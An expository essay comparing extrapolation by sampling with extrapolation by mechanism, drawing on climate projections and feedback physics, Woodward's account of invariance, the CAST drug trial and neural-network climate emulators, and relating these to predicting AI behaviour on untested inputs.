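# Extrapolating by mechanism rather than by sampling: climate projections and the prediction of neural networks

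## Why climate projections cannot be tested like weather forecasts

A climate projection is a calculation of how the Earth's climate would change if emissions or concentrations of greenhouse gases followed an assumed path, usually over several decades. Scientists make projections with computer models that grew partly out of weather forecasting, and governments use the results in setting policy. A forecaster who predicts rain for Tuesday can check the prediction that day, and a forecasting centre that repeats this daily soon has a long archive of scored predictions. But scientists cannot compare a projection for 2100 with the actual climate until that year arrives.

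Another difficulty, besides the wait, is that the air of 2100 may be unlike any that people have measured. Before industrialisation it held about 278 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, according to *Rising greenhouse gas concentrations lead to ice loss and drying soils*, from the Met Office, the British weather service. The global average for 2025 was 426.8 ppm, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026). Twice the pre-industrial level, a standard benchmark in climate science, would be about 556 ppm. The longest series of direct measurements, which the American agency NOAA presents in *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, began on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in March 1958 and includes no value close to 556 ppm. Argus Media reported a World Meteorological Organization estimate that the 2024 concentration was already the highest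 in two million years.

AI developers face a similar problem when they try to predict how a trained system will behave in situations that no test has covered.

### What a projection is and what produces it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, distinguishes predictions from projections. In its glossary, a climate prediction starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates what will actually happen next, while a projection is the simulated response to a scenario that may never come about. The panel's sixth assessment report projected warming of 0.2 to 1.0°C between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 under a low-emissions scenario and 2.4 to 4.8°C under a high-emissions one, as the philosopher Wendy Parker recounts in *Climate Science* (2024). Both can be good projections, though at most one will describe the end of the century.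 If emissions follow neither scenario, a mismatch between the projections and the actual warming is not by itself evidence against the model.

A scenario enters the calculation as a forcing, an imposed change in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. The warming that follows causes further changes, and those that increase or reduce the warming are called feedbacks. Melting ice, for instance, exposes darker ground or water that absorbs more sunlight, which adds to the warming. Climate sensitivity (in full, equilibrium climate sensitivity) measures the net effect as the global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide once the system has settled. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

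Scientists use a climate model, a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, to calculate a map of temperatures and rainfall from a forcing. The model divides the world into a grid and uses physical equations, including those for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, to calculate how air, water and heat move between cells. The cells are typically 100 to 150 kilometres across and the simulation advances about half an hour at a time, so simulating a century can take a supercomputer weeks or months.

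Most clouds are far smaller than a grid cell, so the model cannot simulate them directly. It uses a parameterisation, a simplified formula that estimates the net effect of clouds in a cell from quantities the model does calculate, such as temperature and humidity. These formulas contain numbers that theory does not fix, so modellers adjust them until the output matches observations, often by trial and error. This adjustment is called tuning. Different groups make different modelling choices, which is one reason for running an ensemble, a set of simulations considered together. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects the best-known ensembles. *The Philosophy of Climate Science*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that 35 groups had submitted 89 model versions to CMIP's sixth round in 2020, and that many of these versions share assumptions and algorithms.

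A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. During training, the program makes a prediction about an example, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This is repeated many times. Chatbots run on neural networks, and so do some recent simulators of the atmosphere. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator with 450 million weights, which do the job that fluid equations do in a conventional climate model. It predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input, repeating the process for decades of simulated time. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the inputs used to train a network or to test a claim about it.

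### Why chaos does not settle the matter

Forecasters cannot predict the weather a month ahead, which is an obvious objection to any projection for 2100. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that tiny errors in the starting conditions grow so fast that useful day-by-day forecasts end at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes skilful "hindcasts" (forecasts of dates already past) to at least 33 days, after an optimisation procedure had improved the starting conditions. This shows that such starting conditions exist, but not that forecasters could find them in time for a real forecast.

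Climate is the statistics of the atmosphere's states over a long period, traditionally thirty years. Climate projections aim to predict these statistics, which can remain predictable even when chaos makes the atmosphere's trajectory, the order in which its states follow one another, unpredictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in July three years from now, but July will be warmer than January because more energy arrives from the sun. More greenhouse gas also changes the energy balance, and climate scientists hope to calculate its effect on the statistics in the same way.

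Chaos still affects multi-year averages, though. In *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (2007), Stainforth, Allen and colleagues compared 49 runs of one model that differed only in their starting conditions. Winter rainfall over the Mediterranean basin, averaged over eight years, still varied across a range of about 17%. The real Earth provides only one run, so even someone who waits until 2100 will get a single draw from the distribution that a regional projection describes, which is a rather weak test of the projection.

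### The argument from extrapolation

That 2007 paper also made a much-discussed argument against treating climate models like weather models. It criticized turning the output of complex models into probabilities for the real climate, often by giving more weight to models that better matched past observations.

Forecasters improve weather models by comparing predictions with outcomes, looking for systematic errors, changing the model and trying again. The atmospheric part of a climate model comes out of weather forecasting and has benefited from this cycle, but only for processes fast enough for forecasters to have observed them many times. Models of slow changes in the deep ocean, the carbon cycle or the ice sheets have had no comparable cycle of testing and correction.

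The first premise is that the future climate is a state nobody has experienced. Weather forecasting is closer to interpolation, because forecasters have an archive of many earlier forecasts and the observations that followed, but no such archive exists for projections at high greenhouse gas concentrations. Stainforth and colleagues argue that even if a forecasting system were known to be reliable for the twentieth century, it would have no demonstrated reliability for the twenty-first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a model adjusted to a world with an ice-covered Arctic Ocean, which may do badly once the ice has melted and different processes dominate. The climate would then have entered a new regime, a range of conditions within which a system behaves in broadly the same way.

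Waiting does not help much either, because of the second premise, that modelling centres replace a model long before its projections can be checked. A projection that proved correct in 2100 would support a model that nobody had run for decades. This is probably the weakest of the premises. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* points out, many of today's models were developed from earlier ones and still contain their code, so an old model's success is at least some evidence about its successors.

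The models can still be tested against the past, but the third premise is that data about the past were already used to develop them. Modellers knew the observed record, and had reconstructions of older climates to guide them, while they were building and tuning the models. A model that fails to reproduce these data has a fault, but because the modellers already knew the data, success justifies only what the paper calls "a limited kind of confidence".

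Nobody can therefore calibrate a complex model for the conditions it is meant to forecast, because that would require measuring its errors under those conditions and correcting them. Stainforth and colleagues hold that, for many variables and scales, probabilities derived by weighting models on past performance mislead the people who use them. They add that the models' known structural faults make the problem worse. The argument rests mostly on the possibility that the future climate will be unlike any yet observed. If the climate of 2100 were going to resemble that of 1990, a few decades of new observations could solve the problem of reusing old data. Since it may not, even a perfect match with new observations would leave a gap between the conditions of the test and those of the projection.

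The paper treats human-caused warming as well documented and counts complex models as further reason to take it seriously, so its argument is not scepticism about climate change. It accepts that confidence can come from understanding the physics of a process and from agreement between models built on very different assumptions, though the resulting statements will be more qualitative than one might wish.

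Stainforth and colleagues also make a partial exception for global mean temperature. Researchers can estimate future warming without a large simulation by combining observations with an energy-balance model, which represents the Earth as one point, or a handful of points, that absorbs sunlight and radiates heat. Stainforth and colleagues accept that consistency with these simpler methods supports the complex models' results for global temperature, with a reservation about how ocean circulation, and with it the ocean's capacity to take up heat, might change. They regard the question as open for virtually every other variable and scale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly holds that trust in global temperature trends usually rests less on the models' output than on the physics of the greenhouse effect, with which the models are consistent.

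### Extrapolating by sampling and by mechanism

Extrapolation is inference from examined cases to cases outside the range of conditions examined. Extrapolating by sampling means taking the frequency or trend of a behaviour in the examined cases and assuming that it continues. In an example from Stainforth and colleagues, someone who has spent a lifetime in Spain has seen cars keep to the right on every trip, and may step off a kerb in South Africa looking the wrong way. More years in Spain would not have helped, but knowing that cars keep to the right there because each country sets its own rule would have. Extrapolating by mechanism means using this kind of knowledge: starting from the parts of a system and the interactions that produce the behaviour, and working out what they would do under the new conditions.

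Neural networks trained on weather records show the difference within climate science. ACE2 accurately reproduces eighty years of global temperature trends, but when Watt-Meyer and colleagues changed sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide separately, its responses were not entirely realistic. A plausible reason is that the two rose together over those decades, so a network could match the record without getting either effect right. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports a successor trained specifically to respond to each. When researchers abruptly quadrupled its carbon dioxide, it followed the expected course over ten simulated years, but a closely related version did not.

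NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physical equations and learned components, illustrates how abruptly a pattern learned from samples can stop holding. Its developers did not expect it to extrapolate beyond its training regime, according to *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023). In that paper's tests, the model's response broadly matched that of a conventional model when the sea surface was 1 or 2°C warmer, but looked very different at 4°C. The good results at 2°C did not indicate how much warming it would take for the model to go wrong. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) later found better results at 4°C. The pattern of warming in the lower atmosphere was broadly right, but higher up the simulation produced a pronounced cooling that is probably unphysical.

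In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used the change of seasons as a stand-in for climate change, reasoning that the same physical laws hold in winter, in summer and in a warmer future. They trained up to 200 small networks per region to estimate rainfall, using data from the cooler season, and tested them on the warmer one. They then trained the same designs on 1979–1988 and tested them on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs that generalized better across seasons also generalized better to the later period. These tests extend only to 2025, so using them to rank designs for a climate at 556 ppm still requires extrapolation.

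Conventional climate models are not purely mechanistic either. Their equations of motion come from physics, but their parameterisations rest partly on observations, and a formula for clouds may behave differently in a climate it was never tuned to. The climate scientist Reto Knutti, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants models to "do the right thing for the right reason" because people mean to use them outside the range in which they were evaluated. A good fit to the past establishes at most that a model does the right thing, not that it does so for the right reason.

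Tests of an AI system are samples too. Developers run a network on many inputs, count the failures and infer that it will fail about as often in use. This is reasonable as long as the inputs in use resemble the tested ones, but the count is a much weaker guide when they are out-of-distribution. Climate scientists projecting beyond observed conditions can still use established physics. A trained network also has a mechanism, contained in its weights, but nobody has written it down. For both climate and AI, the question is what can justify confidence in predictions about untested conditions, and how much understanding the mechanism can contribute.

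## What knowledge of a mechanism must include to support extrapolation

Reasoning from a system's parts to its behaviour in a regime that nobody has observed can go wrong in several places. It is sound only if four conditions hold:

1. The same parts and interactions produce the behaviour in the new regime.
2. Each part's law of response, the rule linking what acts on the part to what the part does, still holds there.
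3. Nothing that the description leaves out becomes important.
4. The person making the prediction can calculate the combined effect of the parts accurately enough for the purpose.

This list is a reconstruction of what the inference needs. No single author sets it out in this form, but much of it follows the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000).

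### Where a straight line ends

A steel spring is made of wire 2 mm thick, wound into ten coils 20 mm across. An experimenter hangs loads of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 newtons from it and measures extensions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mm. The points lie on a straight line with a slope of half a millimetre per newton. Extending the line gives predictions of 60 mm at 120 newtons and 65 mm at 130. Another hundred measurements below 10 newtons would fix the slope more precisely but give no sign that either prediction is wrong.

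An engineer can instead calculate the limit from the properties of the wire. A load on the spring twists the wire, and the shear stress at the wire's surface is roughly 8*FD*/π*d*³, where *F* is the load, *D* the width of the coils and *d* the thickness of the wire. For this spring, the stress is about 6.4 megapascals per newton, so the heaviest load in the experiment produced 64 megapascals. If this steel yields, or begins to deform permanently, at 640 megapascals, the straight line ends at about 100 newtons.

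If the stress in the steel stays constant after it yields, the standard theory of twisted rods predicts an extension of about 68 mm at 120 newtons and 108 mm at 130. It also predicts that the spring will stay about 8 mm longer than it was after the experimenter removes the 120-newton load. Above about 133 newtons, the wire has yielded through its whole thickness, and the calculation finds no extension at which the spring would hold the load. These figures are much less reliable than the 100-newton limit, because real steel usually hardens as it deforms and a spring stretched this far no longer has the shape that the formula assumes.

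One fact about the steel was enough to show that the fitted line cannot continue past 100 newtons, but predicting what replaces it requires all four conditions. The 100 newtons is also only an upper limit on where the line holds, since a hook the engineer overlooked might straighten at 70.

### Invariance

Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold while other things change. The changes that matter most are interventions. An intervention on one quantity is a change to it that can affect a second quantity only through the first. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both, but nailing the needle to a low reading does not cause a storm, so the correlation does not hold under an intervention on the barometer. The relation between a spring's load and its extension does hold under interventions on the load, because hanging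 a weight on the spring stretches it.

In Woodward's account, however, a causal relation can fail outside a certain range of changes, which he calls its domain of invariance. His *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) includes the example of a spring whose linear law breaks down when the spring is stretched far enough. An extrapolator therefore has to know both that a relation is causal and how far its domain reaches. The definition of invariance cannot supply the second, which for the spring came from a separate fact about steel.

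The 2002 paper also says that an acceptable model of a mechanism must describe an organised set of parts, with an invariant generalisation for how each part behaves. The model must show how the overall output would vary if the inputs or the parts changed. It must also be possible in principle to change any one of the generalisations without disturbing the others. When a block slides down a slope, for example, greasing the slope changes the friction but not the pull of gravity. This independence allows someone to measure the parts separately and then combine the results for an arrangement that nobody has tried.

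In Woodward's biological example, such a prediction succeeds. The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. According to the biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod, a repressor protein normally blocks the enzyme genes, and a substance formed from lactose disables the repressor. If that is right, a cell with a broken repressor gene should make the enzymes even without lactose, and such cells do. Woodward is more doubtful about psychology, where researchers often draw the mind as boxes joined by arrows but seldom show that anyone could alter one box without altering the rest.

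Three of the four conditions have fairly close counterparts in Woodward's requirements, but the one about omissions does not. A model can meet every requirement for the parts it describes and still omit a part that will matter in the new regime. The cases below suggest that such omissions are the most common reason mechanistic predictions fail.

### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers have debated how anyone could know that the mechanism in an unexamined case is the same as in the examined ones, mostly in connection with animal experiments. In *Causal Disanalogy I*, LaFollette and Shanks (1996) hold that a result in rats supports a prediction about people only if there are no causally relevant differences between rats and people. A part may be missing, as rats have no gall bladder. The same organs may interact differently, or the experimenters may give the rats a substance by a route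 that does not match human exposure. Evolution gives reason to expect such differences even where an organ does the same job in both species, because different arrangements of parts can do that job. LaFollette and Shanks argue that researchers do not know whether a relevant difference exists before testing on humans.

The philosopher Daniel Steel called the resulting difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers study a model, such as the rat, because they cannot study the target directly. To trust the model, they must know that the target works the same way, but if they already knew how the target works, they would not need the model.

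This problem can also arise when extrapolating to a new regime of the same system, because the change that brings about the new regime can alter the mechanism. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, recounts one of the book's cases, an irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. Then landowners, who now had to harvest quickly to plant again, found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers. Wages fell, and rich farmers cut back on the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure workers for the harvest. A correct account of the village economy before the project would have been a poor guide to the economy after it, because the parts no longer interacted in the same way.

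Steel's answer to the circle is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the model step by step, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in a way that matters. They can often compare only late stages, because an earlier difference matters only if it leads to a difference at a later stage. *Models and mechanisms*, which also proposes the method, holds that any account of extrapolation must explain how it can work despite relevant differences, and how researchers can judge a model suitable with only limited information about the target. Comparative process tracing is meant to do both.

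Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce. In the studies Steel draws on, they cause cancer in rats but not in mice, and testing them directly on humans would be unethical. The body processes the poison in two phases. The first is similar in all three species, but in the second, mice detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Any product that is not detoxified binds to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation, which researchers found in live rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that rats are a better model for humans than mice are.

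Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this does not escape the circle, because every comparison in the example used a study of human material, which in their view makes the rat study redundant. They also object that the human evidence came from laboratory samples and did not involve clinical outcomes. These objections conflict, because if the human studies did not measure cancer, they cannot have replaced the rat experiments, which did. The human studies showed that human cells treat the poison much as rat cells do, and the rat experiments showed what the poison does in a whole animal. Neither was enough alone, so Steel seems to be right that partial knowledge of the target can be enough to make a model useful.

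Howick and colleagues raise another objection that is harder to answer. To rely on a late stage, researchers must know that every route to the outcome passes through it, but the drug or poison might also act by an unknown route that bypasses it. Comparing the known stages more carefully does not rule this out.

The method also requires observations of the system being predicted, which researchers could get by testing human cells but cannot get from the climate of 2100. When the new conditions have not yet occurred, researchers can at most ask which parts of the mechanism those conditions are likely to change, and test those parts separately under similar conditions.

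### Incomplete mechanisms and the CAST trial

Howick and colleagues raise two objections besides the circle and the incompleteness of what anyone knows about mechanisms. One is that researchers usually discover mechanisms in tightly controlled laboratory conditions, and the findings may not carry over to ordinary ones. In the laboratory, St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. Yet a clinical study suggested that it did not lower the concentrations of certain steroids in the body, presumably because some other process compensated.

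Mechanisms can also behave paradoxically. Drugs against epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes make depression worse. A defender of mechanistic reasoning can reply that a paradox only means part of the mechanism is still unknown. Howick and colleagues answer that this assumes determinism, which needs its own defence. Their answer is probably too hasty, because a mechanism that caused seizures in a stable 2% of patients would still support predictions about groups, even though it would not be deterministic. A generalisation can also be invariant in Woodward's sense even if it has exceptions. In practice, though, nobody may know the rate or what would change it.

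Their most telling case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Among heart attack survivors, those with frequent premature heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppressed premature beats, so it seemed that the drugs would prevent deaths.

CAST tested this in patients who had at least six premature beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989 and first tried up to three drugs on each (encainide, flecainide and moricizine). A drug suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 patients, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to active drug or placebo. The main comparison therefore tested the drugs in people whose heartbeat they had already changed as doctors intended.

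After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died.

The doctors' account failed the condition about omissions, because it left out a harmful effect of the drugs. The step they had checked, from drug to heartbeat, worked. The step from heartbeat to survival is more doubtful, since premature beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart. In that case suppressing them would do no good, but this would not explain why the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

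The trial's investigators still did not know in 1991 what that effect was. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely candidate. Flecainide slows the electrical impulse that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood, where the impulse already travels unevenly, further slowing may let it circle back and set off the muscle again, which can start a dangerous rhythm. The effect would thus depend on both the drug and the damaged muscle, and suppressing premature beats in the same patients would not reveal it.

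Doctors then extrapolated in the other direction. For more than three decades they have largely avoided flecainide in people with almost any structural heart disease, although most of the CAST patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack and many had weakened hearts. Karakasis and colleagues argue from the mechanism that the danger should be greatest where heart muscle is still short of blood, and that some patients with stable disease might take the drug safely. The evidence so far is mixed. In a Mayo Clinic series of 348 patients who had taken flecainide for at least a year, ten-year survival was similar with and without obstructed coronary arteries. In a much larger group at Emory, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on drugs of flecainide's class than on another drug, sotalol. Doctors had chosen who received which drug, so neither result is as strong as one from a randomised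 trial, and Karakasis and colleagues call for prospective studies. Because the last argument from mechanism proved wrong, it would be unwise to relax the rule on mechanism alone.

Howick and colleagues accept mechanistic reasoning in some cases. Aspirin helps people whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a CT scan can show which kind a patient had. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients once it came into general use. The liver breaks the drug down, and liver function declines in frail old people, so doctors should have suspected a danger. As with the yield point of the spring, knowing one relevant difference was enough for a warning. Predicting that a drug will be safe in a new group is harder, because it requires confidence that the new group does not differ in any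 important way.

### What has been sampled

Knowledge of the parts also comes from observation. The engineer knows the yield point because people have tested other pieces of the same steel, and infers that this piece will behave like them. Howick and colleagues quote Steel as saying that judgments about where a model and its target differ rest on "inductive inferences" from related mechanisms. Even LaFollette and Shanks, who are sceptical of most predictions from rats to people, accept that if concentrated sulphuric acid destroys a rat's tissue, it will probably destroy a human's. They accept this because chemists already know how such acids affect organic compounds, and little of that knowledge comes from studying rats.

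Mechanistic extrapolation therefore still depends on induction from samples, but the samples are of the parts, which can be observed in many settings even if the whole has never been observed in the new regime. How much this helps depends on whether those settings cover the conditions that the parts will meet. Researchers can twist a steel wire until it yields before any spring made from it has been overloaded, and they can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation at concentrations far above today's. They have much less evidence about a component that they have examined in only one neural network. Interactions are usually sampled least, because isolating a part to measure it also removes most of what it would interact with.

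## The physical argument from carbon dioxide to warming

The argument that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet is an extrapolation by mechanism. Nobody has observed today's Earth at 556 ppm, but physicists have measured how the gas absorbs infrared radiation, and scientists can study most of the other steps separately. A reader can work through all the steps with a pocket calculator, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

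### From carbon dioxide to forcing

The Earth receives about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²) of sunlight on average and reflects about 30% of it, according to Schmidt (2022), in *Climate change*. It absorbs the remaining 240 W/m² or so, and its temperature stays steady only if it sends the same amount back to space as infrared radiation. The surface emits nearly 400 W/m², but greenhouse gases and clouds absorb most of this and emit less themselves, because they are mostly colder than the surface. As a result, 159 W/m² less radiation reaches space than the surface emits, the IPCC estimates.

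Carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly at wavelengths around 15 micrometres. Radiation from the ground cannot get through the atmosphere at those wavelengths, so the radiation that reaches space comes from higher up, where there is too little carbon dioxide overhead to block it. Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which this radiation escapes. In the lower atmosphere, higher air is colder and emits less, so the planet loses less heat than it absorbs until it has warmed enough to restore the balance.

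Near the centre of this band of wavelengths, the air is already so opaque that more of the gas makes little difference. The effect comes mainly from the edges of the band, where absorption weakens roughly exponentially with distance from the centre. Each doubling therefore widens the opaque band by about the same amount, and the forcing grows with the logarithm of the concentration:

Δ*F* = 3.93 × log₂(*C*/*C*₀)

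Here *C*₀ is the starting concentration, *C* is the new one, and 3.93 ± 0.47 W/m² is the IPCC's estimate for a doubling from 278 ppm. For the rise from 278 ppm in 1750 to 410 ppm in 2019, this formula gives 2.20 W/m², close to the 2.16 from the IPCC's more detailed calculation. If forcing were proportional to the added gas, it would be 1.87 W/m².

Of the 3.93 W/m², 3.75 comes from calculations that follow radiation through the air in fine wavelength steps, using laboratory measurements of absorption. The uncertainty in this part is about 10% or less. The other 0.18 comes from climate models and corrects for changes in clouds, humidity and air temperature that follow an increase in carbon dioxide even before the surface has warmed. Larger effects mostly cancel within it, including +0.45 for clouds and −0.60 for the temperature of the lower atmosphere. The IPCC has medium confidence in the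 mechanisms behind this correction but low confidence in its size.

### The warming without feedbacks

Warm objects radiate more than cold ones. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the surface emits σ*T*⁴, where *T* is its temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant. Physicists have tested this law on objects far hotter and colder than the Earth. Each degree of warming adds about 4σ*T*³ to this emission, which is 5.4 W/m² at the Earth's average of 288 kelvin (15°C). If the share of surface emission that fails to reach space stays at about 40%, the planet loses roughly 3.3 W/m² more per degree.

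Using more careful calculations, the IPCC estimates 3.22 W/m² per °C, with a "very likely" range (at least 90% probability) of 3.0 to 3.4. Climate scientists call this the Planck response and write it with a minus sign because it counteracts warming. Doubling carbon dioxide holds back 3.93 W/m², so if nothing else changed, the planet would have to warm by 3.93/3.22 = 1.2°C to restore the balance.

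### What the feedbacks add

Water vapour is also a greenhouse gas, and air can hold about 7% more of it for each degree of warming. This follows from the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a law of thermodynamics that chemists have verified for many liquids. Whether the air will actually hold more depends on how it rises, loses its water as rain and sinks again. Climate scientists usually assume that relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum, stays about the same. Both theory and observation support this assumption. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022), in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, cite the modest changes in relative humidity between summer and winter, the response to the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo and recent trends in the tropics.

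Satellite observations imply a water vapour feedback of +1.85 ± 0.32 W/m² per degree, close to the +1.77 ± 0.20 in climate models. Part of this is offset by a change in the lapse rate, which is how fast air cools with height. When moist tropical air rises, its vapour condenses and releases heat, so the upper air warms more than the surface and radiates more to space. This lapse-rate feedback is about −0.50 ± 0.20. Models with more of one effect tend to have more of the other, so the sum is better known than either part. If the two varied independently, the standard deviation of the models' totals would be about 0.28, but it is 0.10. The IPCC puts the sum at +1.30. With both feedbacks included, each degree of warming increases the heat loss by 3.22 − 1.30 = 1.92 W/m², and the warming from doubling carbon dioxide becomes 3.93/1.92 = 2.0°C.

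The next feedback is surface reflectivity, which falls as snow and sea ice melt. The direction of this effect is hardly in doubt, but its size is less certain. Satellite-based estimates of the contribution from Arctic sea ice range from 0.16 to 0.31, largely because researchers account differently for the clouds above the ice. The IPCC's global figure is +0.35, which brings the warming to 2.5°C.

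Clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping infrared radiation, so their effect on warming depends on how each kind responds to it. High clouds tend to rise as the atmosphere warms, so they stay about as cold as before and emit little more to space, although the surface below them has warmed. Low clouds over the subtropical oceans are likely to shrink and let in more sunlight. The broad anvil clouds that spread out from tropical storms may also shrink, which would let more heat escape, but the IPCC has low confidence in this. Using observations, theory and detailed simulations as well as global models, the IPCC estimates that seven such effects add up to +0.42.

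The table shows how the warming builds up.

| Step | Central value | Very likely range | Warming so far | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing from doubled carbon dioxide (W/m²) | 3.93 | 3.46 to 4.40 | – | Laboratory spectroscopy, with a small correction from climate models |
| Planck response (W/m² per °C, as below) | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 | 1.2°C | Laws tested far beyond climate |
| Water vapour and lapse rate | +1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 2.0°C | Tested laws, plus the observed behaviour of relative humidity |
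| Surface reflectivity | +0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 2.5°C | Observed changes in snow and ice, and climate models |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 | 3.4°C | Observed relations, and parameterisations fitted to present conditions |
| Vegetation and atmospheric chemistry | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 | 3.4°C | A few models and limited understanding of the processes |

The value in the last row is near zero because two poorly known effects, −0.16 and +0.15, happen to cancel, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

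With every other term at its central value, a cloud feedback of −0.10 gives a warming of 2.3°C, zero gives 2.5°C, and +0.94 gives 6.1°C. The calculation divides by the net feedback, so as that number approaches zero, each further reduction adds more warming than the last. Raising the cloud feedback therefore changes the warming more than lowering it by the same amount. Warming of 1.5°C would require a cloud feedback of about −1.0, far below the bottom of the range.

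The IPCC lets all the terms vary and gets a median of 3.4°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 5.1°C from this argument alone. Its better-known estimate of 3°C, which has a narrower range, also uses evidence from observed warming and past climates.

### The calculation of 1967

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in the 1890s that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by about 6°C. Mitchell's *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science* recounts that in 1963 the physicist Fritz Möller found that the answer depended so strongly on the assumptions that he doubted whether carbon dioxide affected the climate much at all.

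Möller had balanced the energy gained and lost at the surface but neglected convection, in which warm air rises and carries heat away from the ground. According to Jeevanjee and colleagues, convection and turbulence tie the surface so closely to the air above that neither can warm much without the other. They therefore warm together until the energy entering and leaving the planet at the top of the atmosphere balances. Omitting convection was a serious enough error to make a real effect look doubtful.

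In *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity*, Manabe and Wetherald (1967) presented the first model to combine all the necessary parts. It represented the whole atmosphere as a single column of air and calculated how water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone absorbed and emitted radiation at each height. To represent convection, it mixed the air wherever the temperature fell by more than 6.5°C per kilometre of height, until the drop was back at that value. Manabe and Wetherald held relative humidity fixed and ran the model until its energy balanced. Doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 2°C, and the surface temperature was almost twice as sensitive as when they fixed the absolute amount of water vapour instead.

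With clear skies, the model's warming was close to 3°C, today's central estimate, but the agreement is partly luck. Jeevanjee and colleagues point out that the clear-sky figure left out the feedbacks from clouds and surface reflectivity, and that errors in the radiation calculation happened to compensate. Schmidt reports that a modern repetition with better radiation physics gave 2.8°C. The column model also predicted that the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, would cool as the surface warmed, and later observations confirmed this. Jeevanjee and colleagues consider little in the paper obsolete, because it was limited to questions that a single column could answer.

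Today's models add winds, oceans, ice and often vegetation to this core. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan (2014) observe that models differ in their parameterisations but share the principles of fluid dynamics, thermodynamics and radiation that produce the warming. They also note that decades of adding components have revealed no major error in the earlier parts. Similarly, Schmidt trusts the attribution of warming to greenhouse gases because simple calculations explain the warming and models have continued to produce it as they have become more complex.

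### Where the chain could break

The conditions for extrapolating by mechanism hold very well for the first steps. The absorption of infrared radiation by carbon dioxide and the Stefan–Boltzmann law do not change at 556 ppm. The tight link between the surface and the air above is less universal. In one known failure case, a large nuclear war, smoke high in the atmosphere could absorb so much sunlight that the air below would hardly mix, and the surface would cool while the smoky air warmed. Doubling carbon dioxide would not have this effect, although the link is already weak in some places, such as the polar regions in winter.

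The feedbacks are more likely to change. The arithmetic above treats them as constants, but the IPCC has high confidence that the net feedback weakens as the planet warms, so that each further watt of forcing causes more warming. In most models, the water vapour and cloud feedbacks grow by more than the snow and ice feedback shrinks as less is left to melt. Evidence from past warm climates also suggests that the net feedback weakens with warming. Models show a difference between doubling and quadrupling carbon dioxide, but estimates of its size vary too much for the IPCC to give a figure. It is therefore reasonable to treat the feedback as constant for one doubling, but riskier for two.

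Feedbacks also depend on where the warming occurs. Since 1870 the western tropical Pacific has warmed more than the eastern part. Heat from the west spreads through the upper air across the tropics and forms a lid of warm air over the cooler eastern water, which favors low clouds. Low cloud over the eastern Pacific has therefore increased in recent decades, even as the globe warmed. The mechanism suggests that this trend will reverse if the eastern Pacific catches up, and the IPCC expects it to catch up, based on both models and reconstructions of a past warm period. Someone extrapolating by sampling would instead conclude from the recent increase that these clouds counteract global warming.

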